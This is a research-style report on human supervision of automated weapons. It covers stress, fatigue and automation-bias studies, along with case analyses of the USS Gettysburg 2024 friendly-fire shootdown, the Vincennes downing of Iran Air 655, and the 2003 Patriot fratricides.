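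In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024), Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues applied the stress during the decision. They had 79 American soldiers stand in a virtual-reality room with a mock rifle while a figure in camouflage walked toward them. The soldiers had learned which camouflage pattern friends wore and which enemies wore, but the researchers blended the two, in the hardest cases at 51 to 49 percent. A belt around the torso gave the soldier an electric shock for every mistake in one session and only vibrated in the other.

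The threat of a shock changed when the soldiers decided and how confident they felt, but not how well they told friends from enemies or how ready they were to shoot. In earlier experiments, people under this threat shot more enemies but also more friends. The shocks here may have been too mild to have that effect, because each soldier had set the limit beforehand and the researchers generally stayed one level below it. Blurring the camouflage did affect performance, so better information about the target might have helped these soldiers more than a calmer setting.

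Marksmanship seems to withstand fatigue fairly well. In *Effects of 36 hours of sleep deprivation on military-related tasks*, shooting accuracy did not fall after a day and a half without sleep. Other researchers have found that conventional troops and civilians shoot less accurately when fatigued, which might mean that long practice protects the skill. Checking a machine's recommendation depends more on vigilance, memory and reasoning, all of which declined in the Ranger and SEAL studies.

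### Hunger, heat and lost sleep together

Soldiers on a hard training course are usually tired, hungry and physically strained at once, so their test scores can't show which of these lowered their performance. Experiments that change one condition at a time help separate the effects. According to *Energy Deficiency in Soldiers*, two days of underfeeding alone lowered mental performance during exercise but not at rest. Hunger by itself might therefore have little effect on a seated operator, at least over a few days.

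*Understanding stressors in combination* (Hinde, Wright and Walker, 2026) describes a Norwegian field study that tried to separate the effects of food and sleep. Its 24 soldiers slept less than two hours in total over 107 hours. Nine ate 8,000 kilocalories a day, and the rest ate 1,500. The extra food did not reduce the decline in physical performance, which suggests that lack of sleep was the main cause.

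Lost sleep may be especially harmful in combination with heat. Hinde and colleagues also describe a three-day firefighting simulation in which one group worked in hot conditions, another slept only four hours a night, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Mental performance fell furthest in the group that had both heat and short sleep. The published figures do not make clear whether this loss was greater than the sum of the losses from heat and short sleep alone. If it was, a commander who planned for each problem separately could underestimate their combined effect on a vehicle crew in a desert.

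### Ship command teams under pressure

After the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Through most of the 1990s, its researchers studied the teams that direct a warship's air defence from the combat information centre, where radar and radio reports come together. In simulated scenarios, officers had to judge from incomplete and sometimes contradictory reports whether approaching aircraft were hostile. The researchers could raise the workload by adding aircraft.

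As part of the programme, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained teams of naval officers to recognise signs of stress in one another and to change how they communicated as the pressure rose. Team members learned to pass on information that colleagues would need before they asked for it. In one version of the training, the leader also gave regular short summaries of the situation. The trained teams improved and did better than teams in a control group.

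Other TADMUS researchers redesigned the display. Officers at a conventional console had to remember what each aircraft had done and combine the clues in their heads. The new display showed an aircraft's history in one place, along with the evidence for and against treating it as a threat and the responses that were due. Ships' captains and their tactical officers tried it in simulated scenarios. With the new display, they needed less discussion to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical aircraft early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

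These results suggest that part of what looks like human weakness under stress comes from how information reaches people. They are less informative about mistaken attacks, because a team could get better at taking prompt defensive action, which is the right response to a real threat, and still misjudge an airliner.

### How many seconds a person needs to catch up

A supervisor who looks up from another job must first work out what is happening. Researchers have measured this mostly in drivers, because partly automated cars sometimes hand control back to a person who has stopped watching the road.

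ARI, an American policy group, states that people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimally useful picture of a situation, that their understanding keeps improving up to about 7 seconds, and that further time adds less. It uses these figures to support a proposed five-second minimum for decisions on autonomous attacks. In one of the two studies it cites, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter tested drivers' awareness in a laboratory in 2017.

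Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged how fast each was moving relative to their own. Their placement of the cars stopped improving at clip lengths between 7 and 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. An air-defence operator needs to know what an aircraft is doing as well as where it is, so would probably benefit from more than 7 seconds.

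In a driving simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control from the automation when there was no emergency. Christian Gold and colleagues warned some drivers 5 seconds before they would reach an obstacle and others 7 seconds before. The drivers with less time acted sooner, but their decisions were generally poorer. A short takeover time can therefore mean that the driver skipped the checks.

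Drivers have an advantage over weapon operators because they know how traffic behaves, can see it through the windscreen, and seldom have to consider whether another car is disguised as something else. An operator may see only a symbol that an enemy is trying to make misleading. However, a trained crew on alert might respond faster than a driver who was reading a moment earlier.

The lower limit on reaction time transfers more easily between the two settings. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a former US Navy fighter pilot and professor of robotics writes that even a person paying full attention takes about half a second to act on a problem after seeing it. Someone acting that quickly has no time to investigate whether the machine is wrong.

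### Machine advice about whether to kill

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's answer even when it is better than their own. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, using an identification task set in a national security context. Participants received help from either a human or an AI system, and the helper's supposed competence varied.

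Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little more were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most knowledge. A brief introductory course could therefore make some operators too trusting, but the study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it does not prove that teaching would change one person's trust in the same way. The difficulty of the task and how competent the helper was said to be also affected the results.

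*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to worthless advice. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

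After the participant answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could change the answer, and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision belonged to the human. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes would kill children. The first experiment took place in a laboratory and the second online.

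| Result | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers changed after the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Decisions on firing changed after the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The advice lowered accuracy so much because most first answers were right. A robot that disagrees at random mostly contradicts correct answers, so people who defer to it replace more right answers than wrong ones. In the online experiment, they ended up less accurate than chance.

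Making the robot look and behave more like a person had little effect. In the online experiment, people changed 68 percent of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65 percent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. They were less willing to change a target from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so the robot's disagreement was more likely to stop an attack than to start one.

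Some of this deference was reasonable, given what the participants knew. Nobody told them whether their answers were correct, so they could not find out that the robot was guessing. Participants in the online experiment also thought the robot was better at the task, rating its ability at 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.9. Military operators would normally know something about a system's record, although the system may perform worse than it did in testing if an enemy has learned to fool it.

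The task was also deliberately hard. In the laboratory, participants who kept their answers after the robot disagreed had initially been 66 percent confident on average, compared with 49 percent for those who changed them. The experiments are therefore strongest as evidence about ambiguous targets, where a second opinion from a human is most valuable, and weak as evidence about what people would do if they could clearly see a red cross on a roof.

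### Cadets and the general public

Most of Holbrook and colleagues' participants were students or members of the public, and soldiers might behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares respondents from the US Military Academy with the general public and concludes that the military respondents judge AI more accurately and are less susceptible to automation bias. It attributes this to training in decision-making and AI, and suggests that education can reduce such biases. But cadets and civilians differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

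It also points out that operators are not the only source of risk. If senior officers decide to use a system for a purpose it does not suit, attacks could go wrong even if every operator examines the system's advice properly.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) followed 62 American military cadets who spent three months working with an adviser in simulated command exercises. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war in which saving soldiers meant sacrificing civilians. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill about 4 million.

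Each cadet first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. When the adviser next recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original choice.

Twenty of the 41 cadets advised by the robot changed their minds, as did 10 of the 21 advised by the human. The proportions were almost the same, so the cadets showed no special deference to machines. They may have been open to advice, or they may have thought that being asked again meant they should change their answer. A group that answered three times without advice would have helped distinguish these explanations. The dilemma had no correct answer, so a changed choice was not necessarily a mistake.

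Tossell and colleagues did not compare the cadets with civilians, so the cadets' willingness to change their minds does not contradict the finding that military respondents resist automation bias. People who trust machines less than the public does might still follow their advice often.

None of these findings shows how much worse the problem becomes when time is short. ARI argues that automation bias grows as the time to decide shrinks, citing research on time-critical decision aids. This is plausible because checking advice takes longer than accepting it. But Holbrook and colleagues gave people unlimited time to look at the final image, and they write that their task was not particularly stressful. Their reversal rates therefore may not hold for an operator with eight seconds to respond. That operator might defer more often, or might stick to a first impression for lack of time to consider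 the advice.

### When automation helps the operator think

Automation can also improve human judgment by reducing the load on overworked people. Shmerko and colleagues cite a study of simulated reconnaissance missions in which operators identified targets with the help of machines at different levels of autonomy. With more autonomous machines, the operators had less stress and a lighter workload, and their teams performed better. The TADMUS display likewise reduced how much officers had to remember and sort, but left the judgment to them.

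The Technology and Society article makes a similar case from experience. A pilot about to release a bomb has to fly to the right point, watch for enemy missiles and look for civilians, all in a short time and in physical danger. For a fixed, well-mapped target, a cruise missile can do the flying more accurately, and people can spend days choosing the target beforehand. Remote control also removes the danger to the operator, but the article warns that the time pressure and the flood of information remain.

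*Professional Soldier Assessment of a Rifle-mounted Target Hand-off System* (Levesque, Banko and Binsch, 2015) describes a test of a rifle sight that let soldiers mark a target and show its position to the rest of their section. Eight Canadian infantrymen used it in 32 of 64 simulated missions. They liked the system, but the researchers could not confirm that it reduced mental workload. In the missions where the enemy could hit them, the section had 15 casualties in eight runs without the sight and 17 in eight runs with it. With one section and so few runs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

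Whether an aid helps probably depends on what it leaves the person to do. The schedule recommendations in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, for example, added to the operators' work. Removing too much work could also cause problems. The Finnish conscripts who had missed a night's sleep coped with the busy test but failed at the dull one, so automation that relieves an overloaded operator at noon might make it harder for the same operator to stay alert at four in the morning. Both effects would look like successes in a trial that measured only average workload.

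### What laboratory stress leaves out

Researchers have trouble frightening soldiers in a laboratory. Cantelon and colleagues' shock belt increased soldiers' physical arousal, but it did not make them report feeling worse or strengthen their hormonal stress response. Levesque and colleagues found that soldiers' reported stress and bodily measurements of stress were no higher in high-threat missions than in low-threat ones. Ethics committees would rightly reject an experiment that came close to the real danger. An experiment may therefore find no effect of stress simply because the stress was weak.

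Field courses are harsher, but researchers have little control over them. Hinde and colleagues note that commanders run these exercises to train or select soldiers, so scientists must fit their tests around the programme. During one Norwegian selection course, researchers could not reach the participants in the hardest week. They measured the damage by testing participants before and after that week, but could not find out when it began. Lieberman and colleagues reasonably expect mental losses to be greater in real combat than in their study, but they had no measurements from combat to support this. Fear could also sharpen attention for a while, as it may have done for some of the tired conscripts.

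Experiments also make rare events common. Participants in *A virtual reality test to evaluate dismounted soldiers' cognitive and psychomotor performance* (2026) may have learned that the figures they met often carried firearms, and some responded faster the second time. The test did not confirm the expected effect of lost sleep, but such learning could have hidden it. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, the robot disagreed with participants in half of all rounds, which kept them thinking about whether to trust it. The supervisor of a reliable weapon might see thousands of correct recommendations before the first wrong one, and would have to catch it after months of learning that checking was unnecessary.

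## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American fighter jets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18 Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected safely. The second narrowly missed another Super Hornet. The Navy released a redacted 152-page report on its investigation in December 2025. The case involved serving crews under attack, with real weapons, whereas most experiments use volunteers.

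The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier strike group. Its crew used Aegis, which TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes as a centralised, automated system for command and weapons control. The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and the captain, not Aegis, chose to fire on them. The case is therefore evidence about how people supervise a highly automated combat system with a human in the loop, not about how well a weapon chooses targets by itself.

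### The night of the shootdown

The strike group had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier and had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen for the first time. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* reports that the group's ships and aircraft then spent several hours defending against Houthi cruise missiles and attack drones.

The timeline below comes mainly from Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The times appear to be in Universal Time, three hours behind Red Sea local time, which would put the launches at about 2:25 a.m. locally.

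| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The strike group launches its attack on Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and jets, is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders switch more strike aircraft to air defence |
| Before 11:25 p.m. | The jets head home, and two of them appear on the cruiser's screens as "unknown" |
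| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The *Gettysburg* fires two missiles. A voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

The crew of the first jet saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was chasing a drone. Then it changed course toward them, and they ejected just before it hit. The second crew saw the explosion, followed by another launch. Their pilot switched on the afterburners, and the crew saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that this missile "deactivated before impact", but does not attribute that to an order from the ship.

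### Almost five minutes without an order

The strike group used "command by negation", according to Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. This means the cruiser's captain acts on his own judgment unless the admiral or the admiral's battle watch captain overrules him. The cruiser's captain was in the loop because the ship fired on his decision, while the admiral's staff were on the loop because the attack went ahead unless they objected.

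The staff's first sign that something was seriously wrong came at 11:25, when the strike group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as an enemy cruise missile. Investigators found that for almost five minutes after the first report of the attack, the battle watch captain gave no order to "break engage, hold fire, or cease fire". The choice of order partly determined how late a missile could be recalled, because in US air-defence doctrine "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight continue to their targets, while "hold fire" means stopping those missiles too, if technically possible.

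The missiles were in flight for much less than five minutes. The second crew saw the first missile explode before the second one launched, and both launches took place at 11:25 or 11:26, so the first flight must have lasted less than two minutes. It was probably far shorter, because at an assumed average speed of 600 metres per second, a missile would reach a jet ten nautical miles away in about 31 seconds. In five minutes at that speed, it would travel 180 kilometres, but the first jet was already on its approach to the carrier.

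Saving the first jet after the missile was launched would have been difficult. If the missile's flight took half a minute, the battle watch captain had that long to notice the mistake, understand it and get an order through to the cruiser. An officer who needed 10 seconds to react, like the operator in the earlier air-defence example, could have done this only if the warning came almost at once and the cruiser obeyed immediately.

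The staff had more time to protect the second jet, because the cruiser did not fire at it until the first missile had exploded. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped this second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Both missiles had almost certainly finished their flights by the end of the five minutes, so an order then could have protected only other aircraft, such as a third friendly jet that the *Gettysburg* had targeted but never fired at.

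A prompt order to cease fire might not have worked either. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear such calls. The earlier timing examples apply only if the recipient hears the order and acts on it.

### When missing data looks like an enemy

Two systems, Link 16 and Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), should have marked the jets as friendly. Aircraft report their identity and position over Link 16. With IFF, the ship sends a coded radio challenge that only friendly aircraft can answer. Eyer writes that Aegis sends this challenge automatically before any launch and will not fire if a friendly answer comes back.

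This safeguard works only if the reply reaches the weapon system. According to Eyer, ships under attack that night were to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". A lost reply therefore removed the automatic block on firing and, under that rule, gave the crew a reason to fire. The soldiers in Bryant and Smith's simulation probably made a similar mistake when they shot at friendly forces whom a delayed display showed in a different place.

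The *Gettysburg*'s IFF had been unreliable for some time. Investigators quoted by TWZ list outdated identification data, coded replies that did not appear on the screen, and replies that did not match the ship's other tracking data. Link 16 had been working poorly for weeks. The three-hour outage that evening cannot fully explain the shootdown, since it ended more than two hours before the launches.

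The ship also had worse radar coverage than usual. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, which reduced the coverage of its main air-search radar, and that the strike group's radar plane had a radar fault. The same article states that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with these details. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and an official told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships.

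The shift in the cruiser's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Many crews work safely with faulty equipment because they know about the fault. Here, investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This resembles automation bias, except that the operators trusted the absence of a reply rather than a recommendation.

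Eyer's account suggests some people on the cruiser had better information than Aegis. He writes that one operator received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. When the radar found the jet again after the landing, someone labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, but the message got stuck in the software. Eyer wrote months before the Navy released its report and did not name his sources. The official findings support his general account of IFF and Link 16 faults, but the published excerpts do not confirm what these two operators did.

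If Eyer is right, an autonomous weapon using only the data that got through Aegis might have made the same mistake. But if the software had worked, its automatic check would have blocked the captain's order. The case therefore doesn't settle whether a person or a machine should make the final decision, but it does show that human approval adds little protection when the person relies on the same faulty data as the machine.

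### A crew that did not know the plan

Better knowledge of the flight plan could have made up for some of the missing data. An officer who expects friendly jets to arrive will probably question an unknown contact heading for the carrier. Observers on the *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, so they had less reason to question such a contact.

This belief had several causes. Air Force Times reports that the night's air-defence plan was not fully approved and did not reach every unit involved. The *Gettysburg* took no part in planning the strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. When commanders switched strike jets to air defence, the captain was so surprised that he called his superiors. Some radio messages also went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned.

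The ship had also had little practice with the rest of the strike group. According to The Aviationist, it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned 10-day joint exercise to two days. "We never really got a chance to learn from the integration," one strike group official told investigators. More joint training might have helped the crew recognise how the carrier's jets usually returned. It might also have revealed the IFF fault in a less dangerous place, though it would not have repaired it.

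Investigators wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. This was more a result of the other failures than a separate cause, because the equipment, the planning and the crew had not given him an accurate picture. Investigators also blamed him for letting some of those problems persist.

There is less evidence about fatigue. Business Insider's account of the investigation, republished by Ubirata Online, reports that tiredness may have contributed. Investigators also thought "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the operators to understand what was happening. This is plausible, because it was about two in the morning and the missile and drone attacks had gone on for hours. The studies of sleepless soldiers found large losses of vigilance, but none of the press reports includes how long the *Gettysburg*'s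 crew had been awake.

After the shift change, the new operators may have been fresher than the ones they relieved, but they did not know about the IFF fault when they took over. A rested operator who wrongly believes an instrument is working may be no safer than a tired one who knows it is faulty.

### Why nobody stopped the attack

The Navy expects its sailors to provide "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of such backup on the cruiser as a contributing factor, along with too little joint training and poor cohesion across the strike group.

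Investigators concluded that watchstanders, the sailors and officers on duty, had enough information and time to prevent the attack. If so, a longer veto window alone would not have solved the problem. However, the investigators already knew that the contacts were American jets, which made the signs that they were friendly easier to pick out. The crew had to find those signs among reports of real attacks, in a sea where the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. According to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet*, crews there have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile. If the contact is a missile, waiting to check can be fatal.

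According to Eyer, at least one person on the carrier announced over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but she was not persistent or forceful enough to be heard over the other traffic. The TADMUS team training and display seem relevant to the *Gettysburg*, where different people apparently had different parts of the information needed to identify the jet. Neither would have helped much if the display had received no friendly reply.

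Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* adds that investigators criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. The two problems probably reinforced each other, because a junior operator who doubts the screen has to contradict both the captain and the combat system, with very little time to explain why.

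### The finding against the captain

The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Investigators considered the faulty equipment and poorly prepared crew, but found that he could have understood both problems and reduced the danger. They also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his choices.

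They judged the captain's decision against all the information available to him. That standard is sensible for a captain's responsibilities before the attack, which include finding out whether the IFF works. It is less useful for working out what he could have done in the last few seconds, because information available somewhere on the ship may not have reached him. An engineer trying to prevent the next shootdown needs to know which facts were on the captain's screen and which he heard from others.

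Eyer had warned that the Navy tends to blame a single captain and leave wider problems unsolved. The published findings look further than he feared. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk to the strike group. But the public cannot see how the Navy divided responsibility in practice, because the Navy removed many of the report's conclusions and the names and punishments of those involved. Breaking Defense describes the report as the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released on the *Truman*'s deployment.

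The consequences for the captain, Justin Hodges, are unclear. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him in January 2025. The Washington Times says that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not show whether he was fired for cause.

Eyer wrote that the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16 when the missile hit it. The Navy never recovered the aircraft, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, so nobody can examine its equipment to find out why it wasn't transmitting. The published timeline gives launch times only to the nearest minute and does not show how long the captain had the contact on his screen before he decided to fire. Without that interval, outsiders cannot check the finding that there was enough time to prevent the attack.

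## Other mistaken shootdowns, 1988 to 2026

On the *Gettysburg*, faulty equipment kept correct information from the captain. The crew of another American cruiser, the *Vincennes*, had the correct information on their consoles in 1988 and still shot down an airliner. Official investigators have examined that case, two errors by Patriot missile crews in 2003, and Iran's destruction of a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. Readers can use their findings to compare what each crew knew, how long they had and who could have stopped them.

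### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an Iran Air Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing about 290 people. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (US Department of Defense, 1988) reports Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry. The ship's Aegis system had recorded its radar data second by second, so Fogarty's team could compare the data with what the crew remembered.

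| | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Only a code of the kind airliners use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude near the time of firing | About 12,900 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside the airway, about 3 nautical miles from its centre | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

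The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. One of its guns had jammed, and it turned so hard to keep the other on target that books and equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack that weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and military aircraft.

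Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about the last four minutes but gave most of his attention to the gunboats. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. When he fired, the aircraft was 10 miles away and, at 385 knots, about a minute and a half from the ship.

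The airliner was probably first mistaken for an F-14 because of a range setting. To read an aircraft's identification code, an operator had to set the distance from which his equipment would accept a reply, and this setting did not follow the aircraft. He left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the military code he saw may have come from an aircraft parked at the airfield. He announced a possible F-14, and most of the team accepted it.

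Fogarty's team could not fully explain the reports of a descent. The sailor who made most of them had a console that would have shown a steady climb. Fogarty thought the sailor might have confused range with altitude. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, so they based their explanation on testimony and not on any measurement of stress.

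Some of the errors may have entered the crew's memories after the shot. The aircraft was in fact at 7,800 feet as it fell toward the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The reported speed may have been that of another aircraft. The airliner's track number had changed during the flight, and an operator who briefly called up the old number got data for an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Fogarty nevertheless ruled out a mix-up of track numbers over the ships' data link.

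Several people could have stopped the attack. Rogers relied on his air-warfare officer, who passed on the reports of a descent without checking the console in front of him. The large shared screens did not show altitude. Another officer told Rogers that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark. The admiral commanding US forces in the Gulf approved the attack on the condition that the ship first warn the aircraft, but he had no live data of his own against which to check the ship's account.

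The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, was tracking the same aircraft. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft no threat, and people in its combat information center were shouting that it was an airliner. The published timeline, from which the Pentagon removed many entries, contains no message passing this judgement to the *Vincennes*. The airliner did not answer warnings from either ship, probably because its pilots were busy with air traffic control and were not listening to the emergency frequency.

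Fogarty found no negligence by the crew. He concluded that time pressure, stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role, and that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly near a battle. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data. His recommendation to study stress in such crews preceded the Navy's TADMUS research.

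His superiors disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, in which case checking the altitude might have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably made little difference, because the ship would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" anyway. If Crowe was right, the larger problem was the practice of treating unknown aircraft as hostile until they were shown not to be. The *Gettysburg*'s reported rule, to destroy anything not identified as friendly, had the same weakness.

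### The Patriot errors of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based air-defence system. Its operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar, was coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide what to do. They sent an identification request, received no answer, and fired in self-defence.

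The system had worked as programmed when it misclassified the aircraft. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but waiting is dangerous as a general rule because a real anti-radiation missile would keep coming.

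The crew could have stopped the attack by holding fire, and battalion headquarters might have helped them recognise the aircraft. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The board did not rank the eight contributory factors it listed, which included the classification criteria, the crew's training, the rules of engagement and the planning of aircraft routes.

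On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). *Patriot Wars* (2017) is by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. It explains that after the Tornado incident, commanders had put launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look at a target before the system fired, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode and the precaution failed.

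Radar interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor began searching for its target, it found no ballistic missile and homed on the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

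The tactical director could have left the launchers on standby or aborted the missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry decided that he had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks this was unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The director believed that a further decision would follow his order, so he may not have started looking for reasons to stop until a missile was in the air.

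### Did the automation fail, or training and command?

In both Patriot cases the software was wrong, but investigators disagree about how much that explains. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found three main shortfalls:

- The encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it already had in training exercises.
- Patriot, radar planes and Aegis ships did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
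- Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 times. If its software had detected all nine missiles but misclassified a hypothetical one in 4,000 friendly flights, it would have raised about ten false alarms. Slightly more than half of its alarms would then have been false, even though it classified 99.975 percent of the flights correctly, and a crew trained to trust each alarm would have been misled that often. This is why a system can do well in a test made up mostly of missiles and badly when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

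Hawley puts more weight on the Army's decisions. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little friendly traffic to misidentify. Hawley's early research supported the view that this mode was unsuitable against aircraft. But after Patriot was used against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode, while using less experienced crews and training them less. Crews practised set drills instead of learning when to doubt the system. Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he knows the subject unusually well but also has an interest in showing that he was right.

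These explanations overlap more than they conflict. The Defense Science Board also criticised the training, and Hawley also calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning that it handles ambiguous situations badly. Narrower criteria would probably have prevented the Tornado's misclassification, since the aircraft met the existing ones only because they were so broad. They would not necessarily have prevented the false ballistic missile in the F/A-18 accident, which came from interference. In that accident, the case is stronger for a director who understood the mode, or for software that required confirmation before firing.

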